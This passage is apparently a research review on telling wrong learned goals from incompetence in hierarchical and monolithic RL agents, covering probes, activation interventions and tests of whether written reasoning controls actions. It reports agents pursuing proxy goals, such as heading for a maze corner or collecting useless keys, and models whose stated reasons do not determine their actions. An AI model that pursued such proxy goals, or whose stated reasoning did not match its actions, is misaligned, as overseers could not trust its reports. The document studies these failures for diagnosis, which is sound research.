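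HIQL's manager does not meet this standard on the present evidence. Nobody has identified another destination to which it sends the worker almost optimally. Its value estimates are accurate near the goal and become unreliable only at a distance, as one would expect from an agent with the right goal and poor estimates. It also did badly on long routes from the start, so it had no competent behaviour that a new situation could redirect.

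The PushT manager is a closer case. It succeeds almost perfectly at making the predicted ending look good, which one could call its real goal, but this task exists only inside its own model. In the environment, the agent doesn't competently push the block into some other position. Its designers also wrote the scoring rule, which gives the true goal state the best possible score. The rule could still mislead the manager if the learned encoding made two different scenes look alike, but the experiments give no sign of that.

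*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* links invalid targets to goal misgeneralization, which would lead to a different conclusion about PushT, at least for targets the worker could never reach. Shah and colleagues' standard is more useful here because it requires evidence of an alternative goal, but neither study looked for one. A simple first check would be whether HIQL's bad subgoals cluster around the same places from many starting points, since noise alone should scatter them.

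### Tests that separate a wrong goal from incompetence

Good performance in training cannot rule out a wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point formally. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but conflict sharply elsewhere. If the training process guarantees only that the agent is capable and performs optimally in training, the agent may pursue the wrong goal when the two conflict. A test therefore has to include situations where the goals require different behaviour.

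*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where a proxy goal and the true goal can lead to different behaviour. In one of its environments, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and in most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in those levels. In a distinguishing level, the cheese is somewhere else, so the mouse can go to the corner without reaching it.

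To test for a proxy goal, the paper measures the agent's reward in distinguishing levels and two other quantities. Reward in ordinary levels shows whether the agent learned the task at all. Proxy return in distinguishing levels is the score the agent would have received there if the proxy had been the goal. An agent that earns little true reward but a high proxy return in these levels still has its skills and is using them to reach the corner. An agent that scores poorly on both may simply be unable to use its skills there.

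In both cheese environments, the agents that failed on distinguishing levels had high proxy returns. With standard training, the corner problem persisted until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the second environment, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The third environment, a version of the keys-and-chests task, has no clean proxy because collecting several keys before opening a chest can be efficient. The researchers instead counted the keys the agent was carrying. There were only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent was collecting too many.

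In a hierarchical agent, the engineer can calculate the proxy return from the manager's subgoals as well as from the worker's path. If the subgoals lead to the corner but the worker gets stuck, an engineer looking only at the path would suspect incompetence, but could see from the subgoals what the manager was aiming for. The main limitation is that someone has to guess the proxy, so a manager that pursues a goal nobody thought of will score poorly on both measures and look incompetent.

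Brown and Young avoid having to guess a single proxy. They fitted each agent's object scores to 100 episodes per pair of objects, so that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

Scores of this kind can predict new choices only if the agent's preferences are consistent, meaning that an agent that prefers a ring to a cross and a cross to a diamond also prefers the ring to the diamond. The scores were about 90% accurate on unseen pairs, which is evidence that the agents were not acting at random in unfamiliar mazes. An engineer could run the same test on a manager by recording which of two objects it sends the worker to.

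The agents' training history also helped to explain their preferences. Agents that learned to seek one object and then another often kept valuing the first object's features, even when the second stage did not reward them. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. If a manager fetches useless keys, it is worth checking whether an earlier stage of its training rewarded keys. The pattern may be different for managers, because all the agents were single networks with the same architecture, and Brown and Young trained each only once.

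A learned goal can also be only partly wrong. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available. It trained in episodes of only 25 steps, with monsters almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though it also collected some apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. A manager that has only seen the early part of a task could similarly learn to overvalue what is useful at the start.

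None of these behavioural tests can reliably distinguish a wrong goal from a consistent false belief. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. It may have valued anything that looked like a key, or it may have treated the display as part of the maze. Both explanations predict a high proxy return and consistent preferences.

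### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a hierarchical agent under conditions known to cause goal misgeneralization and then located the fault. The closest work examines a single network that Langosco and colleagues trained to move a mouse to cheese in the top right part of a maze. The post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* identifies one channel, a group of the network's internal activations, that is usually high when the path to the cheese leads up. In a set of unfamiliar mazes where the channel was high, the mouse still went up 95% of the time but usually didn't find the cheese. Changing the channel's values raised success from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This suggests the channel contributes to the fault, but other channels behave similarly, and the network has no manager or worker to assign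 them to.

The maze with the cheese in the corner would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could first train a worker to reach random squares, so that its training doesn't bias it toward the corner, and then freeze it. They would train the manager with the cheese always in the corner and test the agent with the cheese elsewhere. The error is in the manager if its subgoals lead to the corner and the worker reaches them, and in the worker if the subgoals lead to the cheese but the agent still goes to the corner.

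A second version should train both modules together in the corner mazes. Nearly every useful subgoal there lies on the way to the corner, so the worker could learn to go to the corner whatever subgoal the manager sets. Goal misgeneralization could then arise in the worker, the module people usually associate with competence.

To find out which part of the manager caused the error, researchers would have to build the manager from replaceable parts: a reward model, value estimates, a world model and a search procedure. Each hypothesis about which part is at fault predicts a different pattern of results when the parts are replaced.

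| Fault in the manager | Where its subgoals lead when the cheese moves | Change that should help | Evidence against this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values the corner | Efficiently to the corner | Replace the reward model with the true reward | An exact world model alone sends the mouse to the cheese |
| Its value estimates are noisy | In scattered directions when the cheese is far away, but to the cheese when it is near | Average the estimates of several separately trained copies | All the copies make the same mistake |
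| Its world model is wrong | Wherever the false prediction points, such as through a wall | Replace the world model with the simulator | The model is accurate for both ordinary and selected plans |
| Its search exploits the model | To squares that the model wrongly rates as promising | Restrict the search to familiar plans, or use the simulator | The chosen plans turn out as the model predicted |

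An exact world model is the most informative replacement because it distinguishes two faults that otherwise produce the same behavior. If the manager values the corner, the exact model should make the mouse reach the corner faster, as Ngo and colleagues' argument implies. If the manager instead falsely predicts that the cheese is always in the corner, the exact model should send the mouse to the cheese.

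With an undivided manager like HIQL's, researchers could only watch what it does after the mouse reaches the empty corner. The episode continues until the mouse finds the cheese or 128 steps have passed. A manager with a false belief about where the cheese is might correct it and send the mouse to the cheese, while one that values the corner has no reason to. But every successful training episode ended in the corner, so neither kind of manager would have experience of what to do next, and either might behave erratically.

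The experiment also needs a control in which the same agent is trained with the cheese in random places. If that agent also fails to find the cheese, the hierarchy or its training is inadequate, and the failure in the main experiment is only weak evidence about goals. Training time should not be a serious obstacle, since the single-network agents in the original cheese experiments each took about 40 minutes to train on one GPU with the standard method.

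## Looking for a subgoal inside a network without modules

With a hierarchical agent, an engineer can log the square to which the manager sends the mouse. A monolithic network has no such output, and nobody designed any of its internal activations to hold a subgoal. Training may still have produced a variable that does the same job. For the same diagnosis to be possible, that variable would have to meet three conditions:

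1. Researchers can read it from the activations.
2. Altering it changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.
3. The rest of the network then pursues the new subgoal competently, with whatever moves the situation requires.

Suppose an agent with a monolithic network is heading for a useless key, and a researcher changes the variable from "key" to "exit". If the agent then finds its way round the walls to the exit from many starting points, the variable meets all three conditions. If it takes one step towards the exit and then returns to the key, the researcher has probably changed only its next move. If it walks into walls, the change may have damaged the network.

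An engineer could use a variable that met the conditions in place of the manager's log, and then look for subgoal errors and execution errors as they would in a hierarchical agent.

### Reading a variable and altering it

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network in many situations and records the activations at one point inside it. The researcher labels each record with the quantity of interest, such as the object the agent went to next, then trains a simple classifier on some of the records and tests it on the rest. A linear probe calculates

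$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}},$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations and $w_k$ is a vector the probe has learned for subgoal $k$. A complicated classifier might work out the subgoal by itself from information about the scene, so researchers keep the probe simple. They can also train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If that one does much worse, the network has probably done the work.

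A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To test for use, the researcher has to intervene. One method, activation patching, copies activations from a run with a different subgoal into the present run. Another adds a vector, often the one the probe learned:

$$h' = h + \alpha w_k.$$

The network then continues from the altered activations, and the researcher compares its behaviour with that of an unaltered run and of runs given a random vector of the same length. A strength $\alpha$ that is too low has no effect, while one that is too high produces activations unlike any from training and may make the agent behave erratically.

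In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both methods on language models that complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", a model might end the second with "night". In the largest models of three families, probes could often predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions switched to the other rhyme, but almost none of Qwen3-32B's or Llama-3.1-70B's did, whichever layer Ma and Rui changed. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and changing the activations at that word did redirect the rhyme. Their activations at the line break may have held a copy of the rhyme that no later computation used.

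A failed intervention isn't conclusive either, because several components may do the same job. In Gemma, changing any single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) had no measurable effect at the line break, but changing five together redirected 46% of the completions.

Arghal and colleagues also probed the language model that fetched useless keys. They could decode a rough map of the grid and several planned moves from its activations, and the model's actions broadly matched what they decoded. After the model had reasoned in text, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. A match between plan and action is only weak evidence that the model uses the plan to choose its actions, since both could have a common cause.

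*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to produce the planned word and the model also works backwards from that word to prepare a suitable context. It cites an experiment in which researchers replaced a planned rhyme inside a model, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. That result comes close to meeting the third condition because the rest of the model adapted to the new target.

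### Subgoals in a network trained to imitate

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for subgoals in networks that had only learned to predict the recorded behaviour of expert agents. The experts had to visit coloured cells in a set order. In a 7 × 7 grid world, each subgoal was one of four pairs of colours to visit one after the other. In a second environment, each subgoal was a single colour, and the expert had to walk there by controlling the eight joints of a simulated ant.

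The networks learned to predict the expert's next action and the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards, no description of the task and no sign of where one subgoal ended and the next began. Kobayashi and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant.

They then trained linear probes to read the expert's current subgoal after each of the grid network's six layers. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and rose to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing. The network can only infer the subgoal from the expert's moves, so the probes became more confident as the expert kept walking, and some of their errors were probably unavoidable. In the networks trained longest, accuracy fell again near the output.

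For the intervention, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained one matrix $U^{(g)}$ for each subgoal $g$. At every step, this "controller" makes a linear change to the activations $e$ at a chosen layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e.$$

The test tasks were longer than the training tasks, with six pairs of colours in the grid instead of three. None of their steps from one subgoal to the next had appeared in the training tasks. When the researchers switched on the right controllers in the right order, the frozen network completed the test tasks at a high rate.

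The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, even though probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a move, so changing the subgoal in the last layers may be too late to affect the move.

These results are good evidence that the network can pursue a subgoal competently once it has one. They are weaker evidence that it normally uses a subgoal variable, because the researchers trained the controllers to produce the right behaviour rather than deriving them from the probes. A controller could therefore add an instruction that has no equivalent in the unaltered network. However, it could make only a linear change at one layer, so the frozen layers must still have done much of the computation needed to navigate.

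The researchers next removed the need for labels. They trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate controllers from a short code $z_t$:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}.$$

Here $\tilde{z}_t$ is a newly proposed code, and $\beta_t$ is a switch between 0 (keep the old code) and 1 (adopt the new one). During this training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including future timesteps. It learned to keep the switch near 0 and move it to 1 almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed.

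To check what the codes meant, Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour and inserted them into runs on other layouts. Inserting such a code at step 30, often when the ant was heading elsewhere, raised the ant's rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition between colours that was absent from training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes had the expected effect, but most attempts still failed, so they were much less reliable than a good manager's commands to its worker.

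The codes were more useful for learning. On the test tasks, the agent received a reward only after completing the whole sequence, which the original network would do by chance about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. In "internal RL", a new policy that sees only the past chooses the codes, while the original network stays frozen and counts as part of the environment. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, while ordinary fine-tuning and an earlier hierarchical method learned nothing useful within a million episodes.

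Two reduced versions of the method also failed. One, which had to choose a new code at every step, started with a relatively high success rate but did not improve. The other trained the original network and the metacontroller together. Its switch usually changed the code only once, at the very beginning, much like an option-critic agent that runs one option for the whole episode. In the ant environment this happened even though the network had already been trained to predict the experts, so further training can apparently destroy a usable subgoal variable.

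Internal RL in effect turns a monolithic network into a hierarchical agent. The new policy is the manager, the frozen network is the worker, and the layer where the controller acts is the module boundary. An engineer could log the codes, shuffle them or replace them with better ones, as with any other hierarchical agent, but the diagnosis would apply only to the combined agent. In the original network, the probes decoded a belief about which subgoal an expert was pursuing, and nobody has identified a part that chooses the next subgoal.

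### Sokoban agents without a planner

Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, tests choice better because the network has to work out for itself how to reach a reward. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Researchers have mostly studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learns by trial and error and has no built-in planner or model of the game. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores numbers for every square of the board, so researchers can look for a plan square by square.

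Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes to read several features of the agent's future behaviour. They then changed the activations just enough to raise a probe's score for a different answer to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0, \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector for that answer. In the table, the F1 score measures how well the probe predicts, with 100 as a perfect score. The effect is the percentage of interventions that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the possible alternatives worked, because the network often avoids pushes that would trap a box even when an intervention favours them.

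| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next box and the next target are the quantities most like subgoals. Probes could read both to some extent, but altering them in the network rarely changed what the agent did. Only altering the box directions had a strong effect. The probe for these directions also predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

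In the same study, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, in most cases apparently to gain time for planning. The plans that the probe read were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster during them. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps while its network kept running removed about 75% of the early circles. A log of moves can be misleading here, because the circles look like execution errors when every step lowers the score by 0.1 points.

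In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave stronger evidence for the third condition because they required the agent to finish the level. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Their predictions formed connected paths on the board from boxes to targets. As the network ran, these paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

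Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and added to one other square a vector pointing along the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

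In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Random vectors of similar length worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, but their results varied so widely in the walking levels that some of them must have worked well too. The interventions succeeded less often without the "never" vectors, especially in the walking levels, so much of the effect there came from closing off the short path.

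### Correcting a plan the network gets wrong

The interventions so far made a good agent do worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it solve levels it otherwise failed. They built 200 levels, each with a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The agent starts near the first box and can score quickly by pushing it onto the nearby target, but the box then blocks the corridor and the agent can never reach the other box. Without intervention, the agent failed all 200 levels.

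They tried two corrections, separately and together. The first added a vector at the corridor entrance that meant "the agent will step here on its way in". The second added a vector at the first box that meant "the agent will push this box out of the way". Both stopped once the agent had moved the first box, so it had to finish each level without further help. With these corrections, the agent solved some of the levels.

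In the second layer, the vector for entering the corridor was highly successful, while the one for pushing the box did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the vector for pushing the box worked much better than the one for entering the corridor. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts at the second layer or just after it. With a vector in the second layer, the check could then detect that the box would block the way, but the same vector in the third layer would come too late for the check.

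This is the closest equivalent to giving oracle subgoals to a hierarchical agent's worker. The researchers supplied a better intermediate step, left the network's weights unchanged and measured the change in success. In the levels the agent then solved, the network evidently had the skill to do the rest, so the failure came from its plan.

However, the correction for the box almost specifies the next action, so it has the same weakness as an oracle that chooses actions. The correction for the corridor is better evidence because it marks where the agent will have to go later, and the network must still compute what to do with the box.

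The DRC also has no separate worker to hold fixed. The added vector goes into activations that the whole network shares, so it might change how the network carries out a plan as well as which plan it forms. Researchers can't install an ideal worker either, so they can't measure whether bad plans and bad execution interact.

Bush and colleagues designed their Sokoban levels so that one early decision settled the outcome, whereas the oracle experiments with HIQL used standard mazes. The Sokoban corrections therefore show that this kind of failure exists, but not how common it is in ordinary levels.

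They also don't show that the network had the wrong goal. When the agent was allowed to stand still at the start while its network kept running, it solved the vast majority of the 200 levels without correction. In similar levels, the agent solved at least half of those with the shortest corridors without extra time, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. The probes showed that the network first planned to push the box onto the nearby target. With more time, the planned path grew back from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and the plan changed. Without that time, the agent had carried out its plan correctly but had acted before the plan was finished.

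### Plans stored as paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the DRC's plan. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected all of them and identified 59 that store planned paths, which they called path channels. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right.

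To test whether the network needs these channels, they erased what each channel had stored from earlier and let the network recalculate it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

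Altering the channels directly also worked better than using the 2024 probes. It changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with best-case figures of 82.5% and 20.7% for the probes. According to the 2025 paper, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. The low figures for the next box and next target may have the same cause, so the 2024 results don't prove that the network doesn't use those quantities.

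The researchers then worked out from the network's weights how it builds a plan. Some connections start short paths beside the boxes, the agent and the targets. Others extend each path by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in one level, both paths remained active. This mechanism chooses between alternative plans, although the 2024 study had found no clear sign that the network compared them.

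The account was precise enough to predict the effect of changing the weights. The DRC had trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending connections by 1.4, the agent could solve a 40 × 40 level. They also found the same main mechanisms in four separately trained networks.

### Subgoals or only planned moves

A subgoal specifies a result but not the moves to reach it. One way to tell it from a planned move is to transfer the variable to a situation where the same result requires different actions. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a language model that writes programs. Each prompt listed two to four subtasks to carry out in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers found 122 attention heads whose combined output represented the next subtask. They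 could translate this output into plain English, and the translation was right at least 90% of the time three tokens (pieces of text) before the model began writing the relevant code.

When they took the output from a Python program and inserted it into a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in up to 96% of cases. Since C++ requires different text, the heads can't simply have been storing the next words. The scoring was somewhat generous because the language model that judged the results also accepted partial implementations. But this variable comes close to meeting all three conditions.

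The codes for the ant did less well on the same test. They came from other layouts, so the ant had to take different steps to reach the colour, and it usually failed. The controllers trained on labelled subgoals were much more successful in new layouts.

The path channels mostly hold planned moves. An instruction such as "push right from this square" is specific to the board, since it would make no sense with a wall to the right, and a complete plan consists of many such instructions. But a planned push doesn't specify how the agent walks round to the correct side of the box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and then adds the agent's movements where needed, and the stronger effect of altering box directions fits this. If they are right, each planned push would be a very small subgoal for the agent's walking.

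These studies have not found a variable for a larger subgoal, such as "this box goes to that target", that reliably redirects the agent when changed. The network may not need one. If the path from a box meets the path from a target, the box is assigned to that target without a separate decision. In that case, an engineer could change the route but would have no single subgoal to replace.

### Separate in the network or separable by the researcher

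The Sokoban network has a sequence of stages that resembles a manager and a worker. Path channels hold the plan, a few other channels pick out the action for the agent's current square, and the final layers turn it into a move. Altering the last set of action channels changed the next move as intended in 99.7% of cases. If a researcher put the module boundary just before these channels, the worker would only look up the next move in the plan, so almost every failure would count as a manager error.

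The boundary could also go between the boxes' routes and the agent's walking, so that a failure to walk around a box would be an execution error. The network's structure doesn't show that either boundary is right, and the two give different error counts.

The network's current plan is also part of the memory from which it calculates the next one, so the stages don't run in only one direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. Altering the plan therefore tests the network's execution only while the researcher maintains the change.

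The causes of a bad plan are just as hard to separate. The connections that extend a path predict where each push will move a box, and they also spread the positive and negative numbers that determine which path the network chooses. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to value estimates but find that they don't include the penalty for each step. The network generally chooses short paths because those connect first. It would be difficult to replace only the network's values, or only its model of the game, because the same connections contribute to both.

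The programming model blurs the boundary in another way. A transformer can't carry an internal state forward through a long passage of text, because each transfer to a later token uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead repeatedly works out its current subtask by comparing the instructions in the prompt with the code it has written so far. Halfway through a subtask, they changed what the heads read from the instructions, and the model switched to a different subtask. In this account, the model alternates between choosing a subtask and executing it throughout the program.

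The model also has backup routes for this information, whereas a manager's choice reaches the worker only through the manager's output. When the researchers prevented most other heads in the upper layers from reading the description of the next subtask, the 122 heads were enough for the model to carry it out. But when they blocked those 122 heads, the model still succeeded almost as often. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. The prompt listed the subtasks in order, so the experiment shows how the model keeps to a given subgoal rather than how it chooses one.

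Kobayashi and colleagues added the boundary to their networks themselves. Controllers worked less well outside the middle of the network, so the best position for the boundary depends on the network itself. But the network did not have to receive its subgoal in the middle until they installed a controller there.

Natural failures would be better evidence of separate parts than successful interventions. If the parts are separate, the variable should hold a good subgoal that the agent fails to reach in some runs, and a bad subgoal that it reaches efficiently in others. Damaging one part of the network should mainly increase the first kind of failure, and damaging another part should mainly increase the second. The corridor levels provide clear examples of the agent reaching bad subgoals efficiently. Researchers would still need to find runs where it fails to reach good ones, and show that those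 failures depend on a different part of the network.

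## Judging what carries over to networks without modules

Ahn and colleagues traced most of HIQL's failures in mazes to its manager. An engineer whose monolithic agent fails in similar mazes may be tempted to conclude that it, too, mostly picks bad places to go. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. Hierarchical and monolithic agents face the same tasks.
2. These tasks reward agents for choosing good subgoals.
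3. Training will therefore produce a comparable division inside a monolithic network, with one part that chooses subgoals and another that pursues them.
4. Errors will fall on the two parts in similar proportions.

### The same maze, but a different problem

Splitting an agent into modules changes the problem each part has to solve, even when the maze is the same. HIQL's worker only has to reach a nearby state, while a monolithic network has to choose every movement to reach the final goal. A monolithic network trained on HIQL's value estimates would have to rely at every step on the noisy estimates for distant goals. It might therefore dither in a corridor for the same reason that HIQL's manager picks bad subgoals, though an observer would probably call the dithering an execution error.

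Long tasks also may not reward choosing subgoals. They reward sequences of actions that succeed, and an agent can in principle find those one action at a time. The Sokoban network, for example, may assign boxes to targets just by joining paths.

### Whether trained networks divide into parts

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) defined a module as the set of weights a network needs for a particular function. To find a module, they froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept or removed each one, with a penalty for keeping weights the function didn't need.

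Networks that had learned both to add and to multiply used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers. But networks that had to add two separate pairs of numbers in effect learned addition twice, once for each pair. When Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy on the second was still 94% in a feedforward network and 100% in a recurrent one.

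This matters because a hierarchical agent reuses the same worker to walk to the key, the door and the exit. If a monolithic network learns a separate way of pursuing each subgoal, it has no single worker whose competence an engineer could measure. However, the result may not apply to agents. The two pairs of numbers used different inputs and outputs, which seemed to affect sharing more than the similarity of the operations did. A maze agent uses the same inputs and outputs for every subgoal, so it may share more across subgoals.

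Newer work suggests that researchers can miss a functional division in a network if they look for it in individual neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations, in which damage to one part of a network impairs function A but spares B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two of the tasks: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

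In one type of network, removing selected neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Removing subspaces, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons, gave 0.37 or 0.47, depending on how restricted the choice of subspaces was. In another type, whose neurons transform their input differently, even removing neurons gave 0.59.

These results make a hidden division more plausible, but the two tasks shared no computational requirements. A manager and worker are harder to separate because they act in the same run and one depends on the other's output. Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces in vision and language models, for example for syntax and meaning. They tested these subspaces by retrieving similar images and sentences, which shows that the information can be separated but not that the model uses it separately.

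Training also affects how far a network divides into modules. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found that a penalty favouring sparse networks produced compact subnetworks for particular tasks, which they could recombine to rebuild a more complex computation without retraining. Rossigneux (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, produced specialised modules in image classifiers by making parts of the network compete. Rossigneux also warns that separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee them meaningful roles, which fits the weak specialisation of many designed modules. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls earlier evidence on functional modularity mixed, and that still seems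 right.

Even the positive results mostly show divisions between tasks or between kinds of content, whereas the argument for transfer depends on a division between choosing a subgoal and pursuing it. A network could have one subnetwork for fetching keys and another for opening doors, each of which decides when to act and also produces the movements. That network would be highly modular, but it would have no separate manager or worker to which an error could be traced.

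### Why the proportions do not follow

The claim about proportions is the weakest step, because it could be false even if every monolithic network contained a manager and a worker. Hierarchical agents share no pattern of errors that could carry over. The manager was the main problem in HIQL and the worker was the main problem in LADDER, while the balance between manager and worker errors in LAGO changed with the distance to the goal.

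The proportions depend on how good each module is, how far apart the subgoals are, how much time the agent has and which standard the engineer applies. Someone who knew the equivalent facts about a monolithic network would have little need to apply a diagnosis from HIQL to it.

### When a network writes its own subtasks

Some networks fall between the two kinds of agent because they write their subgoals in words. π0.5, the robot model that served as the household robot's worker, can also choose its own subtasks. Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0.5*, 2025) trained it to take a command such as "clean the bedroom", write a subtask such as "pick up pillow", and then produce the movements. People labelled the subtasks in the robot data by hand, and experts provided further examples by directing a robot through tasks one step at a time.

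The model's output has the form

$$\pi(a, \hat{g} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{g}) \; \pi(\hat{g} \mid o, \ell),$$

where $o$ is the robot's observation, $\ell$ the command, $\hat{g}$ the written subtask and $a$ the movements. The movements depend on the observation and the subtask but not directly on the command, so the command can affect them only through the subtask. This is close to a module boundary, although the same transformer handles both steps (with some separate weights for movements). An engineer can log the subtasks and replace them with better ones, and Black and colleagues include an oracle for the high-level step among their comparisons.

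But the equation does not guarantee that the robot does what the subtask specifies, because the observation also affects the movements directly. Suppose the model writes "pick up the cup" when the robot is facing a counter covered with plates. The robot may pick up a plate because robots in the training data usually did so in such scenes. Someone reading the log would suspect an execution error, even though the text had little influence on the robot.

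A written subtask counts as the real one only once someone has shown that it controls the behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for driving models. If a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the observation must have no other route for restoring the original decision. The text and action must agree, but agreement is not enough, because a model could select the action by another route and still write a fitting explanation.

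In the formal version, the action depends only on the last written decision. That is too strict for a robot hand, which can't grasp a cup without information about where the cup is. A more suitable requirement would let the observation affect how the robot pursues the written subtask, but not which subtask it pursues.

To test this, a researcher can overwrite the subtask while keeping the scene the same, and check that the robot competently pursues the new subtask. Some scenes should strongly suggest a subtask other than the new one, since the robot might otherwise do the right thing by responding to the scene alone. Paraphrasing the subtask should change the robot's behavior little. To explain a particular failure, the researcher should also correct the subtask in that run and see whether the robot succeeds.

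Driving models do poorly on tests of this kind. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning that four models write before producing a trajectory. One edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", and another inserted a decision from a different scene. For each edit $T$, they calculated

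$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a),$$

where $a$ is the original trajectory, $a_T$ the one after the edit, $a_{\text{para}}$ the one after a paraphrase, and $D$ the distance between two trajectories. The subtraction removes the effect of merely changing the wording.

Changing the meaning of the written reason moved the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras removes almost everything a driver needs, so the text may still have some effect. One of the models also gives its planner an internal embedding instead of the written text. Still, Manalu and colleagues found the same pattern across models and benchmarks, which is good evidence that a sensible written reason need not determine the action.

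Further training does not necessarily strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its trajectories. Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Written reasoning seems to matter more in some language-model agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, in 396 pairs. The agents gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. The reasoning had less influence once an agent strongly preferred an action, so a late edit to the reasoning that doesn't change the action is weak evidence that the reasoning never mattered.

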